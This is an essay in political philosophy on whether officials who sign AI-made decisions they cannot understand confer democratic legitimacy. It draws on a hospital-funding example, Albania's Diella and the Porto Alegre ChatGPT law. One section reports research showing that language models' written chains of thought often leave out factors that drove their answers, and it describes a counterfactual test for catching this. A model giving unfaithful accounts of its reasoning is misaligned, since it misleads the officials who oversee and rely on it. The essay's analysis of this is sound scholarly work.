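# Whether Authorizing Decisions One Cannot Understand Confers Democratic Legitimacy

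## The question, an example and the basic terms

Political legitimacy is the moral property that makes it permissible to make and enforce a public decision. A legitimate government may impose a tax or a hospital budget on people who dislike it, but a gang may not. In a democracy, the usual explanation for this legitimacy is authorization. Citizens elect officials, the law gives those officials certain powers, and an official's signature turns a proposal into a public decision. Officials have long signed papers that other people wrote, but AI systems add a harder case, the inscrutable decision, whose actual reasoning no human can follow even with time, access and expert help. If an elected official signs such a decision, does it become legitimate?

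### A hospital order in four versions

Suppose an elected health minister has the legal power to set the budgets of a country's eighty public hospitals, and an AI system drafts a new funding order for her. The order is a long formula that fixes what each hospital receives every month. Some hospitals gain money, and a few in small towns lose so much that they have to close a ward. The minister signs the order. The versions of this case differ only in what she knows when she signs.

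In the *open order*, she can follow the reasons. The formula moves money towards districts where patients travel far and wait long. Her staff can show her that travel distances and waiting times produced the figures, and she could tell a town why its ward has to close.

In the *effects-only order*, she knows the content and the effects but not the reasons. Her staff have run the formula and given her an accurate table of gains, losses and expected waiting times. Nobody can tell her why the system divided the money this way.

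In the *track-record order*, she doesn't have the table either. She knows only that the same system set the budgets in each of the past five years and that the auditors were satisfied every time.

In the *blind order*, she has no record to rely on and cannot tell what the order will do. The formula responds to data that the hospitals will send in over the coming year, so neither she nor her experts can predict whether a given town will get more money or less.

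All four orders could have the same text and the same results. Someone who accepts the open order and rejects the blind one must therefore base the distinction on what the minister knows, or on something her knowledge lets her do, such as give the town an answer. The open order looks like ordinary government and the blind order is hard to defend, so the main disagreement is over the effects-only and track-record orders. Understanding comes in finer grades than these four, but they are enough to start with.

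### Legitimacy, authority and authorization

*Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (Buchanan 2002) distinguishes several ideas that ordinary speech conflates. For Buchanan, a body has political legitimacy if and only if it is morally justified in wielding political power, which means attempting to hold a monopoly, within a jurisdiction, on making, applying and enforcing laws. Political authority also requires a right to obedience, so that whoever breaks the rules wrongs the holder of that right. The holder might be the government or, as Buchanan reads Locke, one's fellow citizens. Buchanan also defines "authoritativeness", which is not specific to politics. Someone is authoritative on a subject if the mere fact that she tells you to do something is a compelling reason to do it. Buchanan takes the test for this from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which is whether people act better by treating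 her directives as reasons in themselves, as they would with a good car mechanic.

The three terms raise different questions about the director of a hospital that loses money under the order. Legitimacy concerns whether the ministry may withhold the money. Authority, the right to exercise power over others and to give them duties by command, concerns whether she wrongs anyone by ignoring a lawful instruction to close the ward. Authoritativeness concerns whether hospitals would do better by following the system's budgets than by trusting their own judgment. A system with a good record could easily be authoritative, but that would not settle whether the ministry may withhold the money or whether the director has a duty to obey.

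Buchanan writes about governments as wholes, but the hospital order is a single decision. A legitimate government can issue a decision that it had no right to issue, as when a minister levies a tax that only parliament may levy. So one can doubt whether the hospital order is legitimate without doubting that the government is.

Buchanan also argues that where institutions make democratic authorization of power possible, such authorization is necessary for legitimacy. Authorization is the act by which some people give another the right to act for them or over them. If Buchanan is right, an AI system cannot acquire the right to set hospital budgets just by being good at it, so the legitimacy of the budgets depends on the minister. But authorization may not be sufficient for legitimacy. The example contains two acts that are easy to confuse. Citizens authorize the minister, through an election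 and through the law that gives her office its powers. The minister then signs off the order, which means she formally approves a decision the AI system has worked out. The dispute is about whether the right citizens gave her extends to approving an order she does not understand.

### Acceptance and accuracy

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that much writing on the legitimacy of automated decisions is about something else, commonly public acceptance. The paper traces this substitution to Max Weber, who rested every system of authority on a belief in it, and finds it in the technology scholar danah boyd, who derives the legitimacy of data from a collective belief that the data are sound. It concedes that it is often unclear whether such writers confuse legitimacy with acceptance or simply prefer to study beliefs. Still, someone who calls police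 use of facial recognition illegitimate is not reporting what other people think of it. Acceptance can also rest on ignorance, since Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or a government has a claim to acceptance, and surveys and experiments can measure it. Stone and Mittelstadt think it is an especially poor guide to actual legitimacy where automated systems are involved, because people stop questioning what they use every day, computation looks objective, and owners often keep the workings secret. They still see some use in it, because a government or firm that needs public support will yield to public opinion, so campaigners can influence it by changing that opinion. But even if four-fifths of the public were content with the hospital order, that alone would not show that the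 minister had a right to impose it.

The other substitute is quality, which includes accuracy, fairness, efficiency and expertise. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who may exercise power, how they should exercise it, and for what ends. They argue that legitimacy concerns the "who" question. Their example is a friend who is hopeless with money. You invest well, care about him, and would manage his finances better than he does, but none of this gives you the right to manage them.

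The example is a good one, but it shows less about governments than about friends. Your friend can manage his own money, even badly, without anyone else having to decide for him. But somebody has to set the budgets of eighty public hospitals for everyone, so competence may count for more in choosing who does it. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that some theorists, including Raz, derive legitimacy from results. Calling that view a confusion is a bit hasty, since it is one of the two main positions in the debate.

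They also allow that good ends can sometimes excuse the use of illegitimate power. For example, apartheid South Africa had no right to rule, but its law against murder was still worth enforcing. So "permissible" in the definition of legitimacy has to mean permissible by right, not just the lesser evil in a particular case.

The law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron had argued that agencies weaken their claim to delegated power when their staff do not understand the systems they use. Stone and Mittelstadt place this problem under "how" in their scheme because, in their view, ignorance makes officials use their power badly but does not remove their right to it. On that reading, a minister who signs the effects-only order may be doing her job badly but still have the right to sign. But they add that a grant of power can carry conditions about how the holder uses it, and that a decision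 that breaks those conditions falls outside the grant and is illegitimate. The legitimacy of the minister's order then depends largely on whether citizens authorize her to make only decisions that she understands.

A related disagreement is whether AI creates a new need for legitimation. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich holds that it does not, because governments use it within systems that are already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply in a note that legitimacy is a relation between those who hold power and those subject to it, and that a new party or a new kind of power creates a new relation. Their example is COMPAS, a risk score that American judges consult when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial. The score gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that only the state had held before. In the case of the hospital order, the minister may be using her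 old power with a better tool, or whoever built and tuned the system may now be setting hospital budgets under her name. The first description is harder to defend the less she understands the system's reasoning.

### Two views of what makes a decision legitimate

On the procedural view, legitimacy depends at least partly on how people reach a decision, whatever its results. One reason to hold this view is equality. Stone and Mittelstadt, who are cautiously hopeful about democratic authorization, hold that power is objectionable because it creates unequal standing between those who decide and those who live with the decision. Democracy meets this objection by giving each citizen equal influence over how the collective governs itself, even when the voters choose badly. A proceduralist looking at the hospital order will ask whether the minister won a fair election and kept to the law. Her view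 of the minister's ignorance will depend on what she thinks the right procedure requires. If it requires only an election and a lawful signature, all four versions of the order meet it. If it also requires reasons that officials can give and citizens can examine, the effects-only order is the first whose legitimacy is in doubt.

On the instrumental view, legitimacy depends on how good the results are, usually in comparison with the feasible alternatives. If the AI system's budgets save more lives than any the minister's staff could devise, the order is legitimate, and her grasp of the reasons matters only so far as it helps to catch mistakes. This view can favour a track-record order over an open one if a formula she can follow would be a worse one. Applied strictly, it has the odd implication that the blind order could be legitimate by luck, with nobody able to know it on the day of signing.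 Defenders can avoid this by considering the results one could reasonably expect instead of the actual results, but then the test includes evidence about the system and so again requires some sort of knowledge.

Neither view is about blame, or about who should resign or pay damages when a ward is wrongly closed. Whether a minister had the right to make an order does not determine how much blame she deserves for it.

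### How near practice has come by late 2026

The most famous AI "minister" is Diella, a chatbot on the Albanian government's e-Albania portal with the avatar of a woman in folk costume. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted it to a post covering public procurement. He promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", as reported in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Diella's speech, played on screens in parliament, included the line "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function", which expresses the instrumental view.

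Diella is not legally a minister. The president's decrees left it off the cabinet list and made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the relevant provisions. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the Court held that Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It also held that the use of AI can neither create nor transfer public powers, that institutions must guarantee human oversight, and that responsibility stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power.

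The Court found that the provisions were not general rules open to this kind of review, and that the lawmakers lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers. It did not uphold the arrangement on its merits. A passage in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that, since the virtual minister is not a person, the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. The Albanian news report *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) recounts their argument that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image.

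On the Court's reasoning, the official or body that already holds legal power over a tender must sign the decision. There seems to be little to sign yet. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), the government had still not named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions a year after the appointment, and the head of the procurement agency, Reida Kashta, described the project as still in development. *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports Rama as saying that experts have written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank has approved them, and that building can begin. Under the plan in *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risk and prepare documentation, which is more modest than the original promise.

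If Diella does come to choose winners, the closest match is the effects-only order. An official can see which firm gets which contract at what price, but might be unable to follow the scoring behind the award. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama now promises that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. That would bring the awards nearer to the open order, provided that people can check the grounds for the ranking and not just the paperwork. At the launch, Albanians were invited to extend the kind of trust that belongs to the track-record order, although Diella had no record yet. Any record would also partly belong to AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI officials over allegedly rigged tenders, although ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used the Diella platform in the alleged rigging.

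Governments have also begun to use AI to draft rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft federal regulations. An official who signs such a draft without reading it, because earlier drafts were fine, is in the position of the minister with the track-record order. If she reads it carefully, she can know what it requires, so she has at least the effects-only order. The written explanation that normally comes with a regulation does not necessarily give her the open order, because the model can write the explanation too, and a sensible rationale for a thirty-day deadline may not be what led the model to write thirty rather than sixty. Suppose the official examines that rationale, finds it sound and adopts it as her own. She then has good reasons for the rule, but the process that produced the draft is as opaque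 as before. Whether this counts as understanding the decision depends on whether she has to understand the system's reasons or only her own.

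## What it is to understand a decision, and how much officials understand now

The official who adopts a model's draft regulation has sound reasons for its thirty-day deadline but does not know why the model wrote thirty. Whether she understands the deadline depends on what exactly she would have to understand, and there are at least five possible answers.

The minister may understand up to five things about the hospital order. The first is its content, which is that this hospital receives a certain amount each month, calculated in a certain way. The second is its effects, such as which wards will close and how long patients will then wait. The third is the reasons that make it a good or at least a defensible way to divide the money. The fourth is the process that produced it, including what data went in, what the system did with them, and why these figures came out and not others. The fifth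 is how reliable its source is. She can judge this without understanding the order at all, if she knows who or what made it and how that source's earlier work turned out.

She can have some of these without the others. With the effects-only order, she knows the content and the effects. With the track-record order, she knows little more than how reliable the source is, and with the blind order, she knows at most the content.

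If a decision is inscrutable, the ministry cannot fully understand the process that produced it, though it may know exactly which data the system used. The minister could still read the order, forecast its effects and find good reasons for it, so it is usually an exaggeration to say without qualification that she "cannot understand" it.

### Knowing that a decision is right and understanding why

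Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, distinguishes knowing that a moral claim is true from understanding why it is true. You can gain the knowledge from a friend you have good grounds to trust, even if she gives no reasons. Understanding is harder to pass on because, on Hills's account, it is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true believes the claim and correctly identifies the reason it is true. In suitable circumstances, she can also follow another person's explanation of the claim, explain it in her own words, infer the claim from the reason, and supply the reason when told the claim. She can also infer a similar claim from a different reason, and supply that reason when told the similar claim.

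Suppose a small town's maternity ward should close because it handles very few births and a larger unit is twenty minutes away. A minister who has read this reason in a briefing note can recite it, and may even know why the ward should close. We can test whether she understands by asking her about another town, where births are just as few but the next unit is an hour away over a mountain road. If she can't say whether the longer journey changes the answer, she can repeat the reason without understanding how it supports closing the ward.

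On this account, even an accurate briefing cannot transfer understanding by itself, because abilities take practice. The account also requires the official with the thirty-day deadline to grasp why the decision is right, which may have nothing to do with what led the system to it. Hills requires q to be the real reason why p is true, but q need not have played any part in the adviser's thinking. A minister could therefore understand, in Hills's full sense, why an inscrutable order is right, even if nobody understands the process that produced it.

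Few people object to trusting others on non-moral matters, such as a forecast of waiting times, but a funding order also weighs one town's loss against another's gain, which is a moral matter. A minister who accepts that weighing without this kind of understanding, just because the system produced it, is doing something very like trusting a friend's bare word on right and wrong. Hills thinks that an action taken on such trust can be right but lacks moral worth, because the person does not act for the reasons that make it right. She doesn't think such trust is always unacceptable. One of her examples, from the philosopher Karen Jones, is Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it, and who would do better to take women's word for it. A minister who tends to favour her own region might be in a similar position.

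*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* rejects Hills's list as too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience, and argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. On that view, a former nurse might understand what closing a ward means without being able to explain it well. Both sides are describing a good moral judge, so their dispute has limited bearing on legitimacy, which concerns the right to decide. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only out of self-interest earns no moral credit for it but still has every right to do it. A minister who defers to the system may likewise earn no credit for the order and still have the right to make it.

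### Where opacity comes from, and for whom

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, traces the opacity of computational systems to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. COMPAS is secret because its workings are Northpointe's intellectual property, and disclosure would end that secrecy. A complex system can remain opaque even after disclosure because it has too many parts for any one person to fully understand, although several people together might. Inscrutability is worse and comes mainly from machine learning. A model may weigh billions of relations among its variables, and its outputs can jump or reverse where a person would expect them to change smoothly. For example, the budget a model sets for a hospital might rise with waiting times up to a point and then drop, for no reason anyone can identify. According to Lazar, leading researchers can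 describe in general how such models operate, but in a particular case even they adjust the settings until the model performs well, without knowing why it works.

In *Legitimacy and Automated Decisions*, Bartek Chomanski (2022) uses Jenna Burrell's older scheme, which has technical illiteracy in place of Lazar's complexity. This category is useful for thinking about ministers. A minister who can't read code can take lessons or, more realistically, hire someone who can. She can also require disclosure in the supplier's contract. Neither measure makes an inscrutable system understandable, but if she mistakes her own illiteracy for inscrutability, she may give up on questions that her staff could have answered.

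Access alone does not produce understanding either. Lazar holds that explaining something means giving an audience information from which it can reach a justified understanding, and that what counts as justified depends on the audience's purpose and abilities. If he has built a Lego model of Hogwarts and you want to build one too, you need an account of his method that you can act on. Feeling that you understand is not enough, since QAnon's followers no doubt feel they understand American politics.

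So no single explanation of the hospital order would suit everyone. A hospital's accountant needs to know the order's content. The mayor of a town that is losing its ward wants to know what would have saved the ward. An auditor who suspects discrimination needs to compare pairs of similar hospitals. The minister has to decide whether to sign the order, and then has to defend it in parliament. A printout of every parameter in the system would be useless to all of them. Lazar is most concerned that a reasonably competent citizen be able to check that officials are using their power properly. He calls this the publicity requirement.

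### When a model explains itself

Large language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It is an output like any other, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. If the hospital system were a language model, the minister could read several sensible pages about travel distances and waiting times and still not know how the model fixed the budgets. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the stated steps correspond to the mechanisms that the model used. Those mechanisms are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in what the model does.

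Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put cues into the questions of a standard multiple-choice exam and looked at the cases where the cue had influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence in 59% of those cases, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. That is a large improvement, but in about two cases out of five R1's written reasoning still left out the cue's influence.

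Other tests give quite different numbers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning models reveal their use of a hint in only 1 to 20% of cases, and Young's finding that faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9% across twelve models whose parameters are public. It also cites evidence that a standard form of training that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. A ministry would want its system trained for accuracy, and might get worse explanations as a result.

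The spread in these figures probably reflects differences between the tests as well as the models, and hints in exam questions are very different from hospital budgets. DeepSeek-R1 is also old by now. But *Position* (August 2026) still warns that chains of thought are not guaranteed to be faithful. It also describes a check that the minister's staff could use, in which they change the factors described as decisive in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the model wrote that a long journey to the next hospital was the reason to keep a ward open, staff would shorten the journey in the data and run the model again. If the model still keeps the ward open, its explanation was probably wrong about the reason.

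An unfaithful explanation might still be a good argument for keeping the ward, because a reason can be sound even if it played no part in the system's output. But the minister can't rely on it to predict how the system will treat next year's data, or to tell whether something she would have rejected, such as how the town voted, also played a part.

### Two laws and what the lawmakers knew

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for it, but twelve days later she wrote that she had not known about a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years (Washington Examiner). She said she would have voted no if she had known, which would have defeated the bill. The provision was a 450-word section, by PolitiFact's count, in a bill of some 1,000 pages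 (FOX 10 Phoenix, *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security," she said (MeriTalk). She complained that members do not get the full text until very close to the vote (Latin Times, *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill*). The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, and Trump signed the bill without it three days later (Inside Privacy).

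Greene didn't even know what the section contained, while the minister can effectively read the content in the effects-only order. But the section was in English, and anyone who had read it could have told her what it did. PolitiFact reports that its supporters also argued publicly that a patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation and hold the country back in competition with China.

Lawmakers in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre were ignorant in a different way, because they did not know that ChatGPT had written a bill they passed. Councilman Ramiro Rosário had asked it for a law to stop the city from charging owners to replace stolen water meters. His prompt was 289 characters long, and ChatGPT added suggestions of its own, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). He deliberately chose a boring subject that would pass easily,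 To Vima explains. He submitted the bill to his 35 colleagues without telling them how it was written, The Independent reported. Several committees examined it, the council approved it unanimously in October 2023, and the mayor signed it, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*. Rosário revealed its origin six days after it took effect. Had he done so earlier, he said in remarks carried by Fox News, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote".

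The councillors could read this law and easily see what it would do, and presumably they had reasons for supporting it. They were wrong about how it was written and had no chance to consider whether its source was reliable. The citizens of Porto Alegre seem to have lost only an honest account of where the text came from. Rosário's remark suggests that his colleagues would have cared about its origin, but not that they would have had a good reason to reject it. The source matters more for a funding formula for eighty hospitals, which is much harder to judge by reading than a short law about water meters.

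### The parity objection

Cases like Greene's raise the parity objection, which is that human government is also poorly understood, so AI should not have to meet a stricter standard. Chomanski reaches a version of this objection by starting from an argument about the opacity of algorithms, which he finds in John Danaher's work on algocracy. Danaher uses that term for a system of governing in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and constrain how people deal with the data and with one another. According to the argument, government decisions are legitimate only with comprehension and informed participation, which algorithms prevent because they are opaque. Chomanski weakens this requirement. He holds that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a lack of comprehension is only a prima facie reason to think it diminished.

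Chomanski at first presses the worry harder than most. Suppose a city has to consult the public before it changes a law, and it holds the meeting somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. Everyone is free to attend, but the city can hardly claim to have consulted them. In the same way, he argues, a government can't call an algorithm comprehensible just because anyone with enough money and time could learn to understand it. Most people won't, and this is rational for an ordinary voter, because one vote is so unlikely to change anything.

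But voters are just as ignorant of policies that humans devise. Chomanski concludes that real voters may have little to lose from algocracy, then considers the officials.

Chomanski's example is Queen Oona, who tries criminal cases. The realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or when her polo team has unexpectedly lost. A court sage begins to tell her how likely it is that the defendant is guilty, without ever explaining why, and her verdicts become more accurate. In one continuation, Oona develops a knack for judging that she can't put into words, and her verdicts become more accurate still. In another, she has no such knack but defers to the sage whenever they disagree, and reaches the same accuracy. Chomanski thinks we would welcome the knack. He argues that we should therefore welcome the deference too, since the verdicts are as accurate and Oona is equally unable to give reasons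 for some of them.

The argument is weakest where it moves from Oona's knack to her deference to the sage. The two cases differ in who decides, although Chomanski says they do not differ in other respects. Oona is assumed to have the right to judge. With the knack, she uses that right herself, in a way she can't explain, but when she defers, the sage in effect settles every disputed case. That difference is large for anyone who thinks, like Stone and Mittelstadt, that legitimacy concerns who exercises power. The example is also more persuasive because it concerns criminal guilt. A defendant either committed the crime or did not, so it makes sense to speak of auditors measuring accuracy. No such fact settles how much a rural hospital ought to receive. Lazar similarly argues that we can test opaque medical treatments in controlled trials, while many public decisions have no ground truth to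 test them against.

Chomanski's evidence about real judges is harder to dismiss. He cites a review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer, which found that the reasons judges give for sentences do not reliably indicate what influenced them. In one of the studies, judges setting bail mentioned a complex set of factors, always including the defendant's ties to the community, but the factor that predicted their decisions was the prosecutor's recommendation. The judges' stated reasons were unfaithful in much the same sense as a language model's, and researchers detected this in much the same way, by comparing the reasons with the pattern of decisions.

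Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that critics of AI apply a double standard. They criticize a House of Lords committee for holding that it is unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, a standard nobody applies to people. When a council explains why it will add fluoride to the water, it names the one or two factors that weighed most and defends them briefly. Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations by physical make-up, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a home, her beliefs and desires explain it, and an account of her neurons would only obscure the explanation. They argue that explanations of AI decisions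 should likewise give reasons rather than describe the system's internal workings.

They are right that the internal workings would rarely help a minister. But Mary's explanation is useful because it is more or less reliable. If you know that she is saving for a home, you can predict that she will also turn down an expensive holiday. The faithfulness tests measure whether the reasons a model writes out support such predictions, and so far they sometimes do. The bail study suggests that the same is true of judges' reasons, so this reply does not remove the parity objection, but it does make the objection a matter of measurement.

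Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that this makes it transparent enough. He argues that the hidden workings of human minds are fairly stable, fairly similar across people, and won't lead to anything really outlandish. Even a hungry judge makes familiar kinds of mistakes. AI systems change fast and learn from very different data, so they may develop new ways to discriminate and to hide it. This argument is strongest against the track-record order, because if the ministry replaces its model, five years of satisfactory audits are evidence only about the old one. The argument is weaker against a fixed model, which is more uniform than any group of civil servants, though its mistakes may reach all eighty hospitals at once.

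Lazar thinks the objection takes too depressing a view of human reasoning, but his main reply is that institutions can explain a decision by showing which procedure officials followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they presented, whether they treated like cases alike, and whether those who decided had the authority to do so. This requires neither comparing minds nor knowing anyone's private motives. The bail judges may have been deceiving themselves about community ties, but an observer could still compare the prosecutor's recommendation with the outcome.

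This is a good answer to the claim that human decisions are as opaque as any machine's, but Lazar says that algorithmic decisions could in principle meet the same demands, and that the techniques already exist. The effects-only order could come with a file that lists its data, its stated objective, its treatment of similar hospitals and the name of whoever approved each step. The entry on rationale would be the least informative. Staff could test the rationale by changing inputs, but Chomanski objects that one needs some technical skill to tell whether such tests are trustworthy, so the need for comprehension only shifts from the decision to the tests. That seems a more serious problem for the mayor of the small town than for a minister with a statistics department.

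### Does somebody understand each part?

Another reply to the parity objection is that human ignorance reflects a division of labour, whereas an inscrutable order has a part that nobody understands. Greene had not read the section on AI, but somebody wrote it. In a ministry without AI, a lawyer can explain the wording of the funding order, a statistician the forecasts and an economist the formula, and the minister relies on their combined understanding when signing it.

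The claim is too strong as stated. Probably no one understands all the effects of a 1,000-page bill, whose sections interact. The bail judges apparently did not understand how they reached their own decisions. Committees often settle on figures that no member can defend on their merits, as when one side wants 3%, the other wants 5%, and the law sets 4%. Conversely, people may understand every part of a text even if nobody can explain how it was produced. In Porto Alegre, nobody can say why ChatGPT added the suggestions it did, yet every councillor could understand every clause.

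The claim is stronger if it is about reasons and whether people can recover them when they need to. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people it identified as having received too much in benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, which, according to Lazar, Australia had ruled out on constitutional grounds in the 1990s. The scheme was opaque to the people it pursued, but it contained a rule that lawyers could state in a sentence and therefore challenge. If the system had been inscrutable, they could still have shown that particular debts were wrong or that the errors fell mostly on the poor. But they could not have pointed to the unlawful rule, because there might have been none that a person could state.

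The 4% compromise passes this weaker test as well. The people who chose it can say that it was a compromise, and voters can judge that reason for themselves. Greene's ignorance ended as soon as she learned what was in the text. Chomanski's helicopter is still a problem, since reasons held in a ministry are of little use to a citizen who can't get at them. But journalists, opposition parties and courts can often obtain those reasons on citizens' behalf, provided the reasons exist.

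So the parity objection is fairly strong about effects and about what goes on inside a decision-maker's head, but weaker about reasons. Whether this weakness matters for a given order depends on whether people in the ministry can supply a reason themselves. If the economists can't say how the system arrived at closing a ward but can show that few patients use it and that another is close by, the town has a reason it can dispute. If they can't show anything like this, they can tell a mayor who asks about the closure only that the auditors think well of the system.

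## Authorization: what an official's signature is supposed to do

The minister could also tell the mayor that she owes him no reasons, because the voters gave her the power to decide and she has now decided. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic defence of this answer in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651).

### Owning a decision in advance

Hobbes takes his terms from the theatre. An actor speaks or acts for somebody else, and the author is the person who owns those words and actions, much as a landlord owns land. Authority is the right to do something, and an actor has it when the person whose right it is commissions or licenses him. So an agreement that an actor makes by authority binds the author as fully as if the author had made it himself, even if he doesn't know about it. If you give a steward a general power to sell your land, and he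 sells a field you have never seen to a buyer you have never heard of, the sale binds you.

For Hobbes, a crowd becomes one person when every member agrees to have the same representative. If they give that representative authority "without stint", each of them owns everything he does. On those terms, all four versions of the hospital order belong to the citizens, even the blind one. They accepted the official's decisions before she made them, so neither their ignorance of a particular decision nor hers cancels their authorization.

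But Hobbes makes an exception when people limit what their representative may do for them. They then own only the acts they commissioned, and an agreement he makes against or beyond the commission does not bind them. Democracies don't normally give ministers unlimited authority, so on Hobbes's theory much depends on what the minister's commission contains. It might let her set budgets by any method she likes, or only after weighing what each town would lose. If the statute provides only that the minister "shall determine" the budgets, it isn't obvious which of these powers she has.

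Orwin (1975) points out in *On the Sovereign Authorization* that authorization is only one kind of representation in *Leviathan*. Hobbes also discusses representatives who get no authority from what they represent. A master can represent a hospital, and pagan officials once represented idols and held property in the idols' names. Neither a hospital nor an idol can be an author, so whoever speaks for it gets authority from its owner or from the state. Hobbes's point seems to carry over to machines that make decisions for people. A minister may announce a system's output, but the system has no right of its own to give her. The Albanian Constitutional Court took a similar view of Diella.

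### What a representative has to do

In *The Concept of Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967) distinguishes four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists as formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive. She objects that Hobbes's definition is purely formalistic, meaning that it concerns only the arrangement that gives a representative her position. It settles whether someone is a representative, but not what she has to do or whether she does it well. By this definition, a minister who spends a week on the hospital figures is no more a representative than one who signs them hurriedly.

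Other formalistic theories define a representative by how the arrangement ends rather than how it begins. She is someone who will have to answer to the people she acts for, usually at an election. Pitkin finds the same gap here, because having to answer later does not settle what she should do in the meantime. Voters in a small town can punish the minister at the next election for closing their ward, but they can reasonably punish her for not thinking about the closure only if thinking about it was part of her job.

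On Pitkin's own account, representing people means acting in their interest and in a way that responds to them. The representative must herself act, using discretion and judgment, and the people she represents must be able to judge for themselves, so caring for an unconscious patient doesn't count as representing him. If she goes against their wishes, she needs a good explanation of why this serves their interest. A minister who signs the track-record order has no such explanation, and it's doubtful that she is the one who acts, so she does little representing in this case even though she holds a representative's office.

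That alone does not make the order illegitimate, because Pitkin's account affects legitimacy only if citizens give the minister her power on condition that she acts for them in this fuller sense. In Hobbes's terms that would be a limited commission, so the two accounts are closer than they look. Whether citizens do impose this condition is still in dispute.

The politician and writer Edmund Burke offers awkward support for the view that authorizing decisions one cannot understand confers democratic legitimacy. He told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment. But as Pitkin reads him, he also thought that political representatives represent interests, and that these interests exist objectively, whatever anyone happens to want. In that case, the representative's job is to reason out the right answer, and a machine that reasons better about hospital funding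 would have a good claim to the job. This argument is more plausible for waiting times than for how much one town's loss should count against another's gain.

### From voters to minister, and from minister to machine

The voters authorize the minister, and her ministry gives the machine its task. These two links connect the voters to the hospital order. Hobbes and Pitkin were writing about the first link. The second is newer, and in most cases the voters have had no say in it.

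Lazar argues that proper authorization needs an audit trail that can show, on demand, who made a decision, who authorized that person to make it, and so on back to the people. The hospital order has a trail from the minister's signature to the statute, to parliament and to the voters, but it leaves out everyone who made choices in designing the system. Lazar notes that designing such a system involves countless small value judgments, and that governments often outsource the work to contractors who have no authority to adapt the law. Suppose an engineer at the supplier had to decide how many extra minutes in an ambulance are worth a week off the waiting list. Neither the voters nor parliament authorized the engineer to decide that. The minister's signature authorizes the engineer's choice only if she can approve a choice that she doesn't know anyone made.

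Lawyers have long had to deal with chains of this kind. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is a widely used summary of the American law on agents, who act for other people, called principals. An agent may appoint a subagent only if she has authority to do so, and if the principal must do something in person, no one else can do it for him. Software could not be a subagent, since the *Restatement* defines agency as a relation between persons in which the agent agrees to act, although the company that supplies the software could be. Still, the reason for the rule applies to the minister, since choosing someone for a task does not in itself let her choose who or what will do it.

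This matters most if people gave the minister the power because they wanted her judgment. Suppose a literary prize appoints a novelist as its judge and, without opening any of the books, she gives the prize to the one a shop's software predicts will sell best. The other writers have a complaint even if the best book won, because the organisers could have used the software themselves but asked a novelist. If they had hired her only to carry the books upstairs, she could have paid a student to do it and nobody would have minded. Parliament could likewise have written a funding formula into the statute, but it gave the power to a minister, presumably so that somebody would consider each year how the budgets affect the towns.

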